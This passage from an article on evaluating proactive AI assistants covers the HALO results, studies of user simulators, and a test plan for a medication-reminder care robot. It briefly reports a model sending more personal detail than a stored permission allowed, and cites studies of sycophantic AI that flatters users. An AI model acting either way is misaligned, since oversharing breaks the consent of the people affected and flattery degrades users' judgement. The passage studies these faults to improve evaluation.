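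More intervention came with better results for the Qwen pair, probably because the smaller model was wrong to stay silent more often. Across the whole study, 47% of Qwen3.5-9B's silences were wrong, compared with 24% of Flash's. So a developer can't tell whether an assistant should speak more often without knowing how often its silences are wrong. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking more often.

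Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before its acceptable silences, slightly more than before its acceptable interventions. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from agents that had read something in the person's files or databases, and 40.8% of other reminders. The gap narrowed to about nine percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same checkpoint and adjusted for differences between models.

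A model can read the right document and still send too much. In one scenario, a family's stored permission allows a message with only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words. Claude Opus 5.5 had found the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

HALO's main comparison doesn't include an agent that always stays silent, which would show how many checkpoints needed no help. Each response got one verdict, so the data can't show how often a second annotator would have disagreed. The environment also resets after every checkpoint, so the tenth needless reminder of the day counts no more than the first.

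### Who should judge

HALO's annotators judged help meant for somebody else. The recipient knows things the annotators don't, especially about timing. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes participants who judged an assistant's contributions by how far their own thinking had got. One felt "pressure" when the assistant responded to a half-formed thought, while another wanted it to think further ahead. Experience also matters. One of Xu and colleagues' participants, who had done the task before, disliked having to wait for an instruction on a short, simple step.

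But people also like help that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people prefer AI that validates them, although it can worsen their judgement.

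Measuring help by immediate acceptance also penalises needed warnings, because a person with a false belief has trouble judging a correction until they have seen the facts. The robot Pepper would have failed such a test, since most people rejected its correct statements about the moved balls. When PRISM used only likely acceptance to decide whether to offer help, most of its offers were false alarms.

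A simple remedy is to ask the person once when the help is given and again after they have seen the result. The woman may reject the reminder at first and be glad of it five minutes later, when she has seen the tablet still in its compartment. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to training chatbots. A user buys something on a chatbot's advice and rates the advice only after a simulation shows whether the product meets their needs. This removes the reward for raising false hopes, as long as the simulation predicts the outcome correctly.

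Real outcomes are the best evidence of whether help did good, but they take time to appear and are hard to attribute to the help. A resident's blood pressure next month depends on her diet and sleep as well as her tablets. To isolate the assistant's effect, the evaluator would have to give it to residents chosen at random and compare them with the rest. If the assistant cut the share of residents with complications from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

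### What simulated users can replace

Because human trials take so long, many evaluators use language models to play the users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this practice by having 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most simulators made the agent's work too easy by giving complete information at once and rarely losing patience. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

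Simulators also rated the conversations more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one, couldn't replace people's opinions either. People judged that 70.6% of the tasks that failed this check had succeeded. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people they had studied, it resembled those people less overall.

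The choice of model to simulate the user can change a test's result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, told simulated users that they had an anxious attachment style. The share of their messages that treated the assistant as having a mind rose by 2 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

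Some faults in simulated users are hard to see in the scores. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. In a test of beliefs, a simulated woman might announce at once that her doctor has stopped the drug, so the assistant never has to find out. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), four methods of checking simulators all missed a simulated user that gave one agent kinder feedback than it gave the others, even though this changed the agents' ranking.

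Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For belief tests, that set should include correct warnings that people are likely to doubt, since a cooperative simulator may accept them too readily.

### A test plan

An evaluator of the care robot could proceed as follows. The same steps work for other assistants with different scenarios.

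1. Write scenarios in groups of four. In each group, the woman closes the pill box in the same way. She has forgotten her tablet, her doctor has stopped it, she means to take it after lunch, or she has taken it from another packet and misremembers where it came from.
2. Make two versions of each group. In one, the robot can find out which explanation is true by reading a letter or calling the pharmacy. In the other, it can find out only by asking her.
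3. Run every scenario with the robot, with a robot that never speaks, with one that always asks and with one that always reminds. Record the robot's probabilities before it acts.
4. In separate runs, ask the robot what the woman believes and what she will do next. Then give it her true belief and see whether the help improves. If it doesn't, better belief attribution won't fix the problem.
5. Agree on costs with nurses and residents before looking at any results. Report false alarms, misses, both kinds of refusal, the effort of undoing mistakes and the total value compared with silence. Give the value for each kind of scenario separately and weight it by how often that kind occurs in real homes, because a test with equal numbers of each exaggerates the rare ones.
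6. Use at least two different models as simulated users, and read some of the conversations to check for leaked information. Then repeat a sample with volunteers, dummy tablets and a nurse present. Ask the volunteers to rate the help immediately and again once they know the facts, and have two outside judges rate it as well.
7. In every scenario where the doctor has stopped the drug, leave it on the medication list that the robot receives, and don't tell the robot that the list is out of date. It passes if it asks or checks before reminding her, and if it also helps in the matching scenario where she has forgotten. Run the next morning too, to see whether it has kept the correction. Thirty passes in a row would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, so a robot that handles real medicines needs many more.
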